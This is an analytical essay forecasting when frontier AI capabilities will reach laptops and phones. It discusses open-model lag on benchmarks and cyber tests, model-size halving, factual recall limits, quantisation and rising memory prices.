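An earlier revision supports the same conclusion. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60 and Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on version 4.0. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the same two models at 55 and 43 on version 4.1, so the gap doubled from 6 points to 12 though neither model had changed. The version history lists harder tests and more weight on tasks that a model carries out alone over many steps, but no move to private questions.

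Sceptics can reasonably reply that a new public test is as good as a private one until developers have had time to train for it, and Terminal-Bench-Science is only at version 0.1. Tuning would make the gap widen whenever the tests are replaced and narrow afterwards. The gap did narrow after June. In July, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3 a score of 57, 3 points behind the leader. But a better model would also have narrowed the gap, and Kimi K3 was a new and larger one.

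A gap in points also doesn't translate directly into time. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 12 points on version 5, but by Raschka's count on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, it was only 64 days behind when its weights came out.

### Laptop-size models on the new index

Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on version 5, 38 points below Claude Opus 5.5. Inkling 2 Mini, which is about the same size, also scores 20. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, which is closer to what a phone can hold, scores 2.

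Qwen's score of 20 is for its highest reasoning setting. It scores 17 at the medium setting and 16 at the low one. The highest setting cost $3.53 per task on rented servers, compared with $0.07 for GPT-6 Luna at a setting that scored 21. Part of that difference may come from the price per token, but if Qwen also writes much longer answers, a laptop owner would wait longer and need more memory.

The few scores available don't show small models falling further than large ones on a mostly private index, as they should if developers had tuned the small ones more heavily. Qwen3.8 27B is one point above MiniMax M3, an open model with 428 billion parameters, and three points below an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 1.6 trillion. MiniMax M3 is a little older than Qwen, so that comparison slightly favours Qwen. Still, version 5 seems to have separated closed models from open ones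 more than it separated large open models from small ones.

The lag at 20 points would be the most useful number for a forecast, but Artificial Analysis's table doesn't provide it. On 30 October, the table had no version 5 scores for older closed models such as o3, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so it can't show which closed model first reached 20.

A rough estimate is possible by going through other models:

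1. MiniMax M3 scored 19 on version 5, almost the same as Qwen3.8 27B.
2. On version 4.1, MiniMax M3 scored 44, almost the same as Kimi K2.6 at 43.
3. On Epoch AI's ECI, the first closed model to score higher than Kimi K2.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025.

Willison was already writing about Qwen3.8 27B on 17 August 2026, so the estimated lag is about nine months. That is within the 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI found for gaming cards in 2025. But each step of the estimate adds error, and the last two use indexes with more public material. If tuning raised Kimi K2.6's score, Qwen's true match would be a closed model older than Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag would be longer.

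### How much the lag varies between fields

A single lag can hide large differences between kinds of work. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, started from a popular chart of the lag of open models behind closed ones. The lag was shrinking so steadily that a straight line reached zero by the date in the title. He then repeated the calculation for 18 measures that Artificial Analysis publishes. For each measure in each month, he took the best open model's score and found how much earlier a closed model had first reached it.

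The average lag over the 18 measures stayed just under five months for the whole period. The lag on the coding index fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the others grew moderately. Since the average was nearly flat, the fall of about 13.5 months on the coding index means the other 17 lags grew by about 0.8 months each on average. The 18 measures probably overlap, since the coding index combines several tests, so they are not 18 independent pieces of evidence.

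This result is consistent with both views. Developers of open models compete hardest on coding, and practice tasks for it are easy to build because a computer can check whether a program works. Sceptics would therefore expect the lag to shrink most on coding tests, but the same practice tasks could also teach a model to program well. The result does rule out using the coding lag for other kinds of work. If a forecaster assumed a two-month lag for an ability whose lag is really five or six months, the forecast would be three or four months too early, even before counting any further delay in reaching a laptop.

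Cyber is the best-studied area because network defenders need to know how long they have to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own tasks on older closed models and newer open ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier. The lag was six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

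One of the study's two parts uses narrow tasks to test individual skills, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, at four levels from novice to expert. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks. At all four levels, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

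The other part requires a model to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. The main exercise has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of cyber skills even when it came out. DeepSeek's lag on this exercise must therefore be more than seven months, so the range of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2 better.

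Both open models were further behind on the long exercise than on the short tasks. AISI considers the long exercises weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stops because it lacks the skill to carry out the next attack or because it loses track of a long plan. But the pattern fits version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap grew as the tests moved towards long tasks.

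AISI warns against extending its results to abilities other than cyber skills or to the future. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. The open models in the study matched closed models from before those jumps, so the study doesn't measure how long open models take to match a jump of that size. However, AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so their measured lag is probably slightly too long.

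Epoch AI's separate estimate for cyber skills is six to seven months, which overlaps with the upper end of AISI's range. Neither figure includes the device lag, and AISI did not test any laptop-size model.

### Tests that belong to an era

Cloutier and colleagues think it is a mistake to measure open models' lag on one set of tests across several years. People design a benchmark to tell apart the models of its time. Developers improve their models until the best ones score near the top, and everyone moves on to another benchmark. A long-running average therefore mixes old tests, on which open models have nearly caught up, with new ones, on which they have barely started to catch up.

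They divide the history of language models into three eras and use four benchmarks for each. Within an era, they set the best result on each test to 100 and average the four. They then measure how long open models took to match the closed model that opened the era:

- In the early era, when progress came mostly from larger models, Llama 3.1 405B closed the gap to GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024. Their claim that the time halves with each era implies that this took about 17 months.
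- In the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview in September 2024, an updated DeepSeek-R1 took 8.5 months.
- In the agentic era, in which models carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5.

They call the halving remarkably consistent, but that consistency depends on which closed model starts the last era. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the tests they used, and open models needed six months to match it. If the last era starts with GPT-5.2, the time open models took to catch up fell by less than a third from the previous era. In any case, three eras with starting points chosen afterwards can't establish a trend.

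The figure for Opus 4.5 has some independent support. AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind Opus 4.5 on narrow cyber tasks, and on the ECI, Kimi K2.6 is five months behind Gemini 3 Pro. These are different tests, and AISI wrote its own tasks. If tuning for public benchmarks explained most of the catch-up, the open models of April 2026 should have shown a clearly longer lag on AISI's tasks, at least on short tasks.

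The eras also explain the pattern in the Artificial Analysis index. A closed laboratory finds a new technique and moves ahead on tests that need it, then others work out the technique and catch up. If an ability needs a technique that open developers already know, the recent lag of about five months to an open model is a reasonable guide for forecasting. If it depends on something new, open developers first have to discover how it works, and a lag measured at the end of the previous era will probably be too short.

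### Practical jobs on a laptop

Testing a model on new tasks drawn from ordinary work avoids the question of what its developer trained it for. One programmer tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 this way on a MacBook. He wrote down the correct answers to 138 checks before running anything, and a script marked the results.

The models did routine jobs almost perfectly. Two of the three correctly decided, for all 14 questions, whether an outside tool was needed and which one. When turning sentences into structured data, each model filled in 39 or 40 of 40 fields correctly. With its reasoning mode off, the largest model (25.2 billion parameters) wrote ten working functions out of ten in 51 seconds.

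The models did worse on tasks that required more exactness. The smallest model got only two or three out of six text-matching patterns right. Reasoning raised its score on database queries from five out of eight to eight, but made every model worse on the programming tasks. With reasoning on, the largest model wrote five working functions instead of ten and took 14 minutes. A published score for a model's reasoning mode may therefore be a poor guide to how well the model does a particular job with reasoning switched on.

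These tests can't measure a lag, because the programmer didn't run any frontier model on the same checks. They also didn't separate the models, because they were too easy. Of the 87 checks that all three models completed, they passed between 80 and 84, although the largest model's file was three times the size of the smallest. The harder checks might have separated them, but only the smallest model ran those, because other programs had taken up too much of the laptop's memory. With ten functions or six patterns per category, one mistake moves a result by 10 to 17 percentage points.

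Models small enough to run on a laptop can pass more than 90% of one person's routine checks, but the best of them score 20 on an index of difficult professional work. They can already turn sentences into structured data, but it is still unclear when they will be able to make a change to a large program that its maintainers would accept.

### An experiment that would settle most of it

To measure the effect of tuning, someone would have to run the same private tasks on old frontier models and new small ones. AISI has done this for large open models in one field. Extending it to Qwen3.8 27B would give that model's lag on private tasks. Subtracting its lag on public tests from that figure would give the effect of tuning in months.

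Artificial Analysis still reports live speeds for o3, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so it could presumably run version 5 on all three. If o3, from April 2025, already scores 20, Qwen's lag is at least 16 months and the sceptics are largely right. If the first closed model to reach 20 is GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 2026, the lag is about six months and the public tests are only slightly misleading.

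Some details could distort the comparison. The old models would need the same software for using tools as the new ones, or the lag would partly measure progress in that software. The organisers should test the small model in the compressed form that fits on the device, with a text length the device's memory allows. The tasks should range from easy to hard, as AISI's narrow ones do, because a model that scores 2 out of 100 can't be placed accurately on a timeline. Running a private test on a closed model sends the questions to its developer's servers, so the organisers would have to keep replacing some of the questions.

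The experiment would also have to happen before companies withdraw their old closed models. Once a company switches one off, outsiders can't run it on a new test and have only its old public scores for comparison. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model and test it years later.

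## How small a model with a given ability can be

The model size needed for a given ability can't keep halving forever, so forecasters need to know whether the decline will end before the model fits the device. A trillion-parameter model is 4.6 halvings away from fitting on a 32 GB gaming card and eight away from the size of a phone model, about 4 billion parameters. If progress stopped after five halvings, the ability would reach gaming cards but not phones with today's memory.

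Nobody has worked out how small a model can be and still, for example, write a working program. More is known about storing facts, because researchers have measured roughly how much information a parameter can hold.

### Ways of fitting an ability into less memory

Developers can train a small model on far more text than its size would seem to justify. The largest model in Meta's first Llama series saw about 22 tokens for each of its parameters, while Llama 3 8B saw about 1,900. The developer pays for the extra training once, and the user's device needs no extra memory. A common equation for a model's loss, its error in predicting text, shows the limit of this approach:

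loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to training runs. Extra text shrinks only the last term, so the smallest model that could ever reach a loss of L has this many parameters:

smallest N = (A ÷ (L − E))^(1/α)

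This floor applies to only one training recipe. Better data or a better design changes the equation's constants and lowers the floor. The equation describes text prediction, and skills a model learns later through reinforcement learning may behave differently.

Distillation trains a small model on a large model's output, which can include step-by-step reasoning that most web pages lack, so the small model learns more from the same amount of text. But it still has to store what it learns, and compressed models are often less capable per parameter than the originals. Distillation therefore seems to reduce training effort more reliably than it reduces the number of parameters needed.

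Quantisation shrinks the file without changing the number of parameters. mlx-community's *Inkling MLX* lists several compressed versions of Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter open model from the American company Thinking Machines. The 16-bit size and the last column below are calculated from the parameter count:

| Nominal bits per parameter | File size | Actual bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 1,950 GB | 16 |
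| 4 | About 560 GB | 4.6 |
| 3 | About 454 GB | 3.7 |
| 2 | 329 GB | 2.7 |

Going from 4 bits per weight to 2 shrinks the file by 41% instead of half, because the file also stores scaling factors and keeps some parts at higher precision. On a logarithmic scale, that is about three quarters of a halving, or less than three months of progress at the densing law's rate. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that a 2-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Flash lost slightly more quality than is usual at 4 bits, even though the publisher kept the most sensitive layers at 8 bits.

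Mixture-of-experts designs reduce how much data a device reads for each token, but not how much it stores. According to Raschka, most of Inkling's layers have 256 selectable experts, and each token uses six of them plus two that are always on. Each token uses 41 billion parameters, or 4.2% of the total. With the 4-bit version, a device reads about 24 GB of the 560 GB file for each token.

Developers can recover some of the storage by pruning, which means deleting parts of a trained model. IT之家's *TML 发布循环 Transformer 模型 Inkling 2 Mini，多项表现在 100B 以内领先* reports that Thinking Machines kept only the 128 most-used of the original 384 experts in each layer of Inkling 2 Mini, which removed two thirds of the expert weights. Pruning soon reaches a limit, though, and the least-used experts may be the ones that handle unusual subjects.

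A small model can also make up for its size by reasoning for longer, but this takes more time and cache memory. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that Inkling 2 Mini generates about 152,000 tokens for an average task on the Intelligence Index. At 50 tokens per second, a laptop would need about 51 minutes to generate that many.

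### Running the same layers several times

Another way to do more computation with the same weights is to run some layers more than once, as Inkling 2 Mini does. A language model normally passes each token once through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers and runs the middle 12 three times, so each token gets 48 layers' worth of computation. A conventional model with 48 such layers would take about twice the memory, so looping can at most halve the memory needed here. It saves less if repeating a layer helps less than adding a new one.

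To measure the effect, Thinking Machines trained a research model that can run different numbers of passes (*Introducing Inkling 2 Mini*, 2026). Without writing out any reasoning, the model had a time horizon of 16 seconds with one pass and 37 seconds with three. The time horizon is roughly how long a person would need for the tasks the model can do. On a test of multi-step reasoning, the model kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as it had used in training.

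Looping slows a model down because the device has to read the repeated layers again on each pass. Inkling 2 Mini uses 3.4 billion different parameters per token. Counting repeats, it reads 5.4 billion, a fifth as many as the dense Qwen3.8 27B. The two models have the same score on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, but Artificial Analysis found that, on rented servers, Inkling 2 Mini took 9 minutes per task and Qwen took 38.

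The memory saving is much smaller, because Inkling 2 Mini, with 26.4 billion parameters, is hardly smaller than Qwen. Looping may have saved more memory than this comparison suggests, because a mixture-of-experts model usually has to store more parameters than a dense model of the same ability. Still, these two models provide no evidence that the size needed for a score of 20 fell between August and November 2026.

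### How many facts fit into a phone

Bojie Li argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) that the densing law holds for skills such as reasoning but not for facts. A model can't deduce the year a particular university opened from its other knowledge. Even if it can narrow the date to a range of about 500 years, picking the right year takes 9 bits of information, which the weights have to store.

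He draws on two measurements of how much information weights can hold. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and Morris and colleagues (2025) found about 3.6. For a phone-size model with 4 billion parameters, this gives:

4 billion × 2 bits = 8 billion bits = 1 GB

4 billion × 3.6 bits = 14.4 billion bits = 1.8 GB

The phone model's file takes about 2.2 GB at 4 bits per parameter. One gigabyte of facts is a small part of what people have written down. Bojie Li cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, would take about one trillion parameters. If capacity is proportional to size, the phone model has room for 0.4% of Wikidata.

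The two measurements differ mainly because they count different things. Allen-Zhu and his co-author trained models on invented facts and counted the knowledge the models had learned. Morris and colleagues counted everything a model had memorised about its training text, beyond what it could predict from general patterns. A model can memorise a string of words without being able to use it to answer a question, so the second figure should be higher. For a forecast about factual questions, the first figure, 2 bits, is more relevant.

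Both figures are upper limits. Real models also need parameters for grammar and skills, and a rare fact may appear only a few times in their training data. The figures also limit how far a model can be quantised, because a file with 2 bits per parameter can't hold 3.6 bits of memorised text per parameter. The more a model stores per parameter, the more it should lose from compression.

### Recall follows size more closely than reasoning does

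To test whether such a limit holds for real models, Bojie Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. An easy one is who composed the ballet *Giselle*, and a harder one is when National Pingtung University of Education was founded. He tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. At that rate, a 40-billion-parameter model would score about 22 points lower than a trillion-parameter one, and a 4-billion-parameter phone model about 38 points lower.

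For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while the number used per token explained 41%. This fits the idea that facts are spread across all the experts. In 30 comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off, reasoning raised scores by only 2.3 points on average and didn't help on the most obscure questions.

His most important result for forecasting is that, among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models recalled barely more facts than older ones of the same size. The gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the densing law's halving time of 3.5 months had applied to factual recall, the gain would have been 1.29 points a month.

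In his data, halving a model's size lowers recall by about 4.5 points. At a gain of 0.13 points a month, the size needed for the same recall would therefore halve in almost three years. At 0.33 points a month, the upper end of the 95% interval, it would halve in 14 months. Even at that faster rate, the size needed would take more than five years to fall from one trillion parameters to 40 billion, compared with 16 months under the densing law.

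Benjamin and Lawrence reran an earlier version of this study and found two serious problems. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, often because several researchers or places shared a name. The code also rounded negative scores up to zero, which made small models look better than they were. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. The result over time still held in every check they made, including comparisons between models from the same developer and within the same model family. They also note that this result doesn't refute the densing law in general, because the law doesn't concern the recall of rare facts.

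The current version of the paper removes many of the ambiguous questions and no longer deducts points for wrong answers. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Two models of known size that Li didn't use to fit the curve suggest that the method is roughly right for open models. The method estimates about 1 trillion parameters for GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion, and 313 billion for MiniMax M3, which has 428 billion. It is less accurate for models that often decline to answer. It estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 is about a quarter of the size of Opus 4.5, which Li attributes to more refusals rather than a smaller model.

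When a closed model's size is secret, a forecaster could use such an estimate as the starting size in the halving-time formula. The estimate's 90% interval extends about 3.2-fold in each direction, or 1.7 halvings. At 3.5 months per halving, this adds about six months of uncertainty either way.

A second study reached a similar conclusion using academic references. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of publications, and others had fewer than 50. Software then checked whether the references existed and had the right authors, titles and dates. For 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, this formula explained 60% of the variation in quality:

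quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters and S is the number of publications on the topic. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Smith and colleagues suggest that a model stores more facts than it has room to keep separate, so the facts interfere with each other. More parameters reduce the interference, and more mentions of a fact in the training text make it stand out from the interference.

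In the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in parameters raised quality by about 0.22 for Meta's Llama models, while a tenfold increase in publications on a topic raised it by only 0.08 across all the models. Together, these figures roughly imply that a model with a tenth of the parameters would do equally well only on topics with about 600 times as many publications. Small models can therefore do quite well on popular subjects and still do very badly on specialist ones.

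Neither study compares recall with reasoning in the same pair of models, but Thinking Machines has released a useful pair. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) claims that the smaller model performs comparably to Inkling at a quarter of the size. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* gives the scores in the first three rows below, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the last two:

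| | Inkling | Inkling-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 version | 41 | 40 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 87% | 89% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 30% | 32% |
| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 40% | 31% |
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | 63% | 57% |

Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters and Inkling has 975 billion. The smaller model did slightly better on the two tests that need the most reasoning, but it recalled far fewer facts. It scored 9 points lower than Inkling on AA-Omniscience, close to the 8.7-point drop that Bojie Li's slope would predict on his own questions for a model that much smaller.

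The hallucination rate is a model's wrong answers as a share of all the questions it didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. It was lower for the smaller model, so it is a poor measure of stored knowledge. It can also change easily. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that it fell from 61% to 27% in the next generation, mainly because the model attempted 53% of the questions instead of 77%. Correct answers rose from 32% to 34%, while scores on a set of research-level physics problems rose from 34% to 56%.

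That small rise in correct answers is weak evidence against the idea that a model's knowledge depends on its size. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the new model has 594 billion parameters, more than twice as many as its predecessor. On Li's slope, that increase should have added about 5 points, 3 more than it did. The new model's caution could explain the difference, if the older model would have guessed right on one in seven of the questions that the new one declined.

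Thinking Machines accepts the distinction between reasoning and knowledge. It writes that looping doesn't let Inkling 2 Mini store more facts, and that "knowledge is mostly a function of total parameter count". Extra passes improved its research model's results on long texts but not on four tests of knowledge, which supports this.

### Looking facts up instead of storing them

A small model doesn't have to store a fact in its weights if it can look it up. Phones have much more storage than memory, so an owner could keep a large reference library on one and load into memory only the pages needed to answer a question. Thinking Machines says Inkling 2 Mini makes up for its lack of knowledge by looking things up. Among open models of similar size, it leads on BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, which test online research, and on MCP Atlas, which tests the use of outside tools.

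Earlier research also supports this. Smith and colleagues cite work by Mallen and others, who found that models could reliably recall only popular subjects and needed to look up the rest. However, the results for Inkling 2 Mini compare it only with other small models, so they don't show how close it comes to a large model that can also search.

How well search can replace knowledge stored in the model depends on the task. If someone asks for the maximum dose of a named drug, the question contains the search term, and a small model with a good reference book should do nearly as well as a large one. Diagnosing a rare disease is harder, because the model has to connect the symptoms with the disease before it can look the disease up. A programming assistant has a similar problem if it has no stored knowledge of the library the user needs. Translation into a language with little written material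 may be harder still, since every sentence could need several searches, and the results would fill the device's limited memory.

The model also has to detect when it lacks the information to answer. Smith and colleagues found that the smallest models in a family can produce references that have the right form but are made up. A device that searches only when its model's confidence is low would miss many of these errors. Inkling 2 Small's lower hallucination rate suggests that training can help, but that model is far too large for a cheap device. A simpler solution is to make the small model search every time, though this slows its answers.

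The index scores give a rough idea of how much stored facts matter for professional work. Qwen3.8 27B is only 3 points below DeepSeek V4 Pro on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, although DeepSeek has about 60 times as many parameters. On Bojie Li's slope, that difference in parameters corresponds to 28 points of recall. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, so if it followed the same slope, it would lower the small model's index score by about 4 points. That is more than the whole gap, so the small model would be at least level on everything else. The real contribution is uncertain because AA-Omniscience also penalises wrong answers. Many of the other tests supply the documents a model needs, but office work often does too.

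A forecaster can use a short halving time for abilities where the user supplies the information or the model can easily find it. If the ability depends on recognising obscure things unprompted, the halving time for facts is more appropriate, and the arrival date will depend mostly on how much memory cheap devices have. Developers might also move some of the knowledge to disk, as with the lookup table that Qwen4-35B-A3B uses.

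### Progress that only helps large models

Models that can reason may also shrink more slowly than recent rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and others, found that some improvements help much more when developers use a lot of computing power. It tested well-known improvements one at a time on small models, and together these explained less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, compared with an earlier estimate of about 22,000-fold for the whole field between 2012 and 2023. Much of the difference came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over older networks grows with training compute.

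Suppose a new method doubles efficiency for a small training run, and that factor grows by 50% with every tenfold increase in compute. For a run 10,000 times larger, the method improves efficiency about tenfold (2 × 1.5⁴). A forecaster who measured the gain on the large run and assumed it applied to the small one would overestimate the small run's gain about fivefold.

This weakens an optimistic argument in Neil Thompson's *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. He compares a leading developer, whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year, with one who spends $1,000 a year. Both benefit from algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year and chips that improve 1.4-fold. The performance gap first widens and then narrows, because each further increase in compute helps the leader less.

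The argument assumes that both developers get the full 2.8-fold gain from algorithms. In the worst case, the small developer gets none of it and benefits only from better chips. If loss falls towards a fixed minimum as a power of effective compute, the gap would then take 1.7 times as long to peak and be 2.7 times as wide when it did. It would still close eventually, but a forecast based on the original figures would be much too early.

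The finding matters less for cheap devices than it first seems, because Gundlach and others measure scale by training compute, and training a small model such as Llama 3 8B can use a great deal of it. Small models also already use transformers, and distillation can give them some of the gains from a large training run. The finding would matter more if the next big improvement needed many parameters to work, since a phone can only run a small model and extra training couldn't make up for the missing parameters.

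### What would show a floor

The most direct evidence of a minimum size would be a fixed score that no smaller model could reach, even after several halving times. Qwen3.8 27B scored 20 on version 5 of the index and was available by mid-August 2026. At 3.5 months per halving, a model with 13.5 billion parameters should match it by about the start of December 2026, and one with 7 billion by mid-March 2027. Missing one of these dates would be only weak evidence against the densing law. But if the smallest model to score 20 still had more than 20 billion parameters at the end of 2027, it would be more than four halvings larger than the law predicts, and the law would have failed at this level.

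The record for the smallest model to reach a target score could stop falling because developers stopped training models of around 10 billion parameters. A stall therefore suggests a physical limit only if developers are still trying to beat the record. The best test would be to train models of different sizes with the same recipe, each until more data no longer helped. If the small models levelled off below the target score, and small models from the next generation did too, there would probably be a real minimum size.

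A model with spare capacity loses less from quantisation than one whose weights are nearly full. If the loss from 4-bit compression grew from 1–3 points to, say, 5 or 6 in newer models of the same size, that would also suggest that developers were running out of spare capacity. Someone would have to test the compressed models to detect this, because published scores for full-precision models wouldn't show it.

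Researchers could test whether a lack of facts or a lack of skill set the floor on model size by running a small model and a large one on the same tasks, with and without a search tool. If search closed most of the gap between them, the small model lacked facts, and a reference library on disk would largely solve the problem. If the gap remained even when both models had every document they needed, the small model lacked skill, and the owner would have to wait for a better training method or buy a device with more memory.

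## Whether cheap devices are getting better

Some forecasters expect next year's phones, laptops and graphics cards to have enough memory for larger models, so frontier capability would reach all of them sooner. Others think memory in cheap devices has stopped growing, so all the progress has to come from smaller and better models.

The long-term record supports the optimists. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) found in *Intelligence per Watt* that the memory of hardware for running AI locally grew about 126-fold between 2012 and 2025. That is a doubling about every 22 months.

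Such growth helps more when models shrink slowly. If the size needed to match a trillion-parameter model halves every 3.5 months, as the densing law predicts, the growth cuts the wait for that ability to reach a 32 GB card from 16 months to 14. If the size halves only once a year, it cuts the wait from 56 months to 36. Forecasters can therefore almost ignore hardware only if they trust the densing law.

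However, the 126-fold growth spans more than one kind of device. Much of it came in one jump, from under 20 GB to over 200 GB, when Apple and others let the processor and graphics chip share one large pool of memory. That jump accounts for at least 3.3 of the seven doublings, and buyers had to switch to a different kind of machine to benefit from it.

### How much hardware has contributed so far

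Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried to separate the contributions of models and hardware. For each year from 2023 to 2025, they paired the best model that ran locally with the best hardware for it. They tested the pairs on questions that need only one reply and calculated:

intelligence per watt = success rate ÷ average power

The last row below follows from the two rows above it:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
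|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120B |
| Hardware | Quadro RTX 6000, 24 GB | RTX 6000 Ada, 48 GB | Apple M4 Max, 128 GB |
| Success rate | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Success rate per watt | 0.00079 | 0.0018 | 0.0042 |
| Average power | 293 W | 271 W | 171 W |

Intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to models and 1.7 to hardware. These factors match the rise in the success rate and the fall in power, respectively.

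This split understates how much hardware matters for predicting arrival dates. The gpt-oss-120B file is 63 GB, too large for the 24 GB card of 2023, so some of the improvement credited to models was possible only because the newer machine had more memory. The split also changes if efficiency is measured by energy per answer instead of power. By that measure, efficiency rose 18-fold in 16 months, and hardware contributed a factor of 5.9 because newer chips also finish sooner.

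The success rates use two different standards. For ordinary chat questions, an AI judge had to rate the local model's answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025. For the other questions, the answer had to be correct. The best single model succeeded on 88.9% of chat questions but only 64.9% of a set of reasoning questions.

The paper's most quoted result is that local models can handle 88.7% of the questions. That figure assumes the right model is always picked for each question from more than 20. An owner would have to store several models and guess in advance which to use. Even with perfect selection, about 59% of the engineering problems in the reasoning set could not be solved by any local model.

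### Memory and bandwidth by device

Top laptops have become faster, but their maximum memory hasn't grown. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists a maximum of 128 GB for Apple's M3 Max, M4 Max and M5 Max laptops, while memory bandwidth rose from 400 GB per second in November 2023 to 546 and then to 614 in March 2026. For a dense 70-billion-parameter model that reads 40 GB per token, the maximum speed rose from 10 tokens per second to about 15. The faster laptop can't hold a larger model, but some models that were too slow before now run at a usable speed.

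The RTX 5090 raised gaming cards' memory from 24 GB to 32 GB. That is a quarter of the top laptop's memory, but the card reads its own memory almost three times as fast, at 1,792 GB per second.

Phones are short of both memory and memory bandwidth. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list the iPhone 16 Pro with 8 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 60 GB per second, about a tenth of the M5 Max's. A dense 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits reads 2.2 GB per token, so this phone can generate at most 28 tokens per second. Doubling the memory without raising the bandwidth would make room for an 8-billion-parameter model, but the phone could then generate at most 14 tokens per second with that model.

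### Why memory became expensive

Phones, PCs, graphics cards and AI servers all use memory from the same few manufacturers, which serve data centres first because they pay more. The research firm TrendForce, cited in Centrum.cz's *Nvidia zrušila vylepšenou RTX 5080 s 24 GB paměti*, says that manufacturers moved capacity in 2026 towards servers and the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, which left less for graphics cards.

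The market research firm IDC estimates that AI orders and multi-year contracts tie up about half of memory capacity. According to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), average prices in the second quarter of 2026 rose 47% for DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, and 63% for NAND flash, which stores files.

IDC doesn't expect the memory shortage to ease before the second half of 2028. New production lines should open that year, but IDC thinks their output will go to AI and servers first. ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage* reports that some large cloud providers have secured supplies through 2030 and 2031. These contracts reduce how much of any new capacity can go to consumer devices, though they don't prove that the shortage will last that long.

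Forecasts of the shortage's effects have so far been too mild. In July, *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines* (Wang, 2026) reported that phone makers thought shipments might fall by less than 10% in 2026. IDC now expects a 14% fall. Between August and December, IDC also raised its forecast for the increase in the average phone price in 2027 from about 7% to 16.5%. The research firm Counterpoint forecasts a 6% fall in shipments in 2027, compared with IDC's 12.6%. A glut is also possible if demand from data centres weakens just as the new production lines open.

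### What happened to phones and PCs

IDC expects the average phone to cost $586 in 2026 and $682 in 2027, compared with about $455 in 2025. Part of the rise comes from a drop in shipments of phones under $200, which should fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. In the third quarter of 2026, the Chinese manufacturer Xiaomi shipped 29.1% fewer phones than a year earlier while its average price rose 39.8% to $222, according to 72news.ru's *Спрос ИИ на память обвалил мировой прогноз поставок смартфонов* (2026).

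According to Counterpoint, some manufacturers have also reduced the memory in their phones (Bez Kabli, *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million*, 2026). A buyer may therefore pay last year's price for a phone that only has room for a smaller AI model.

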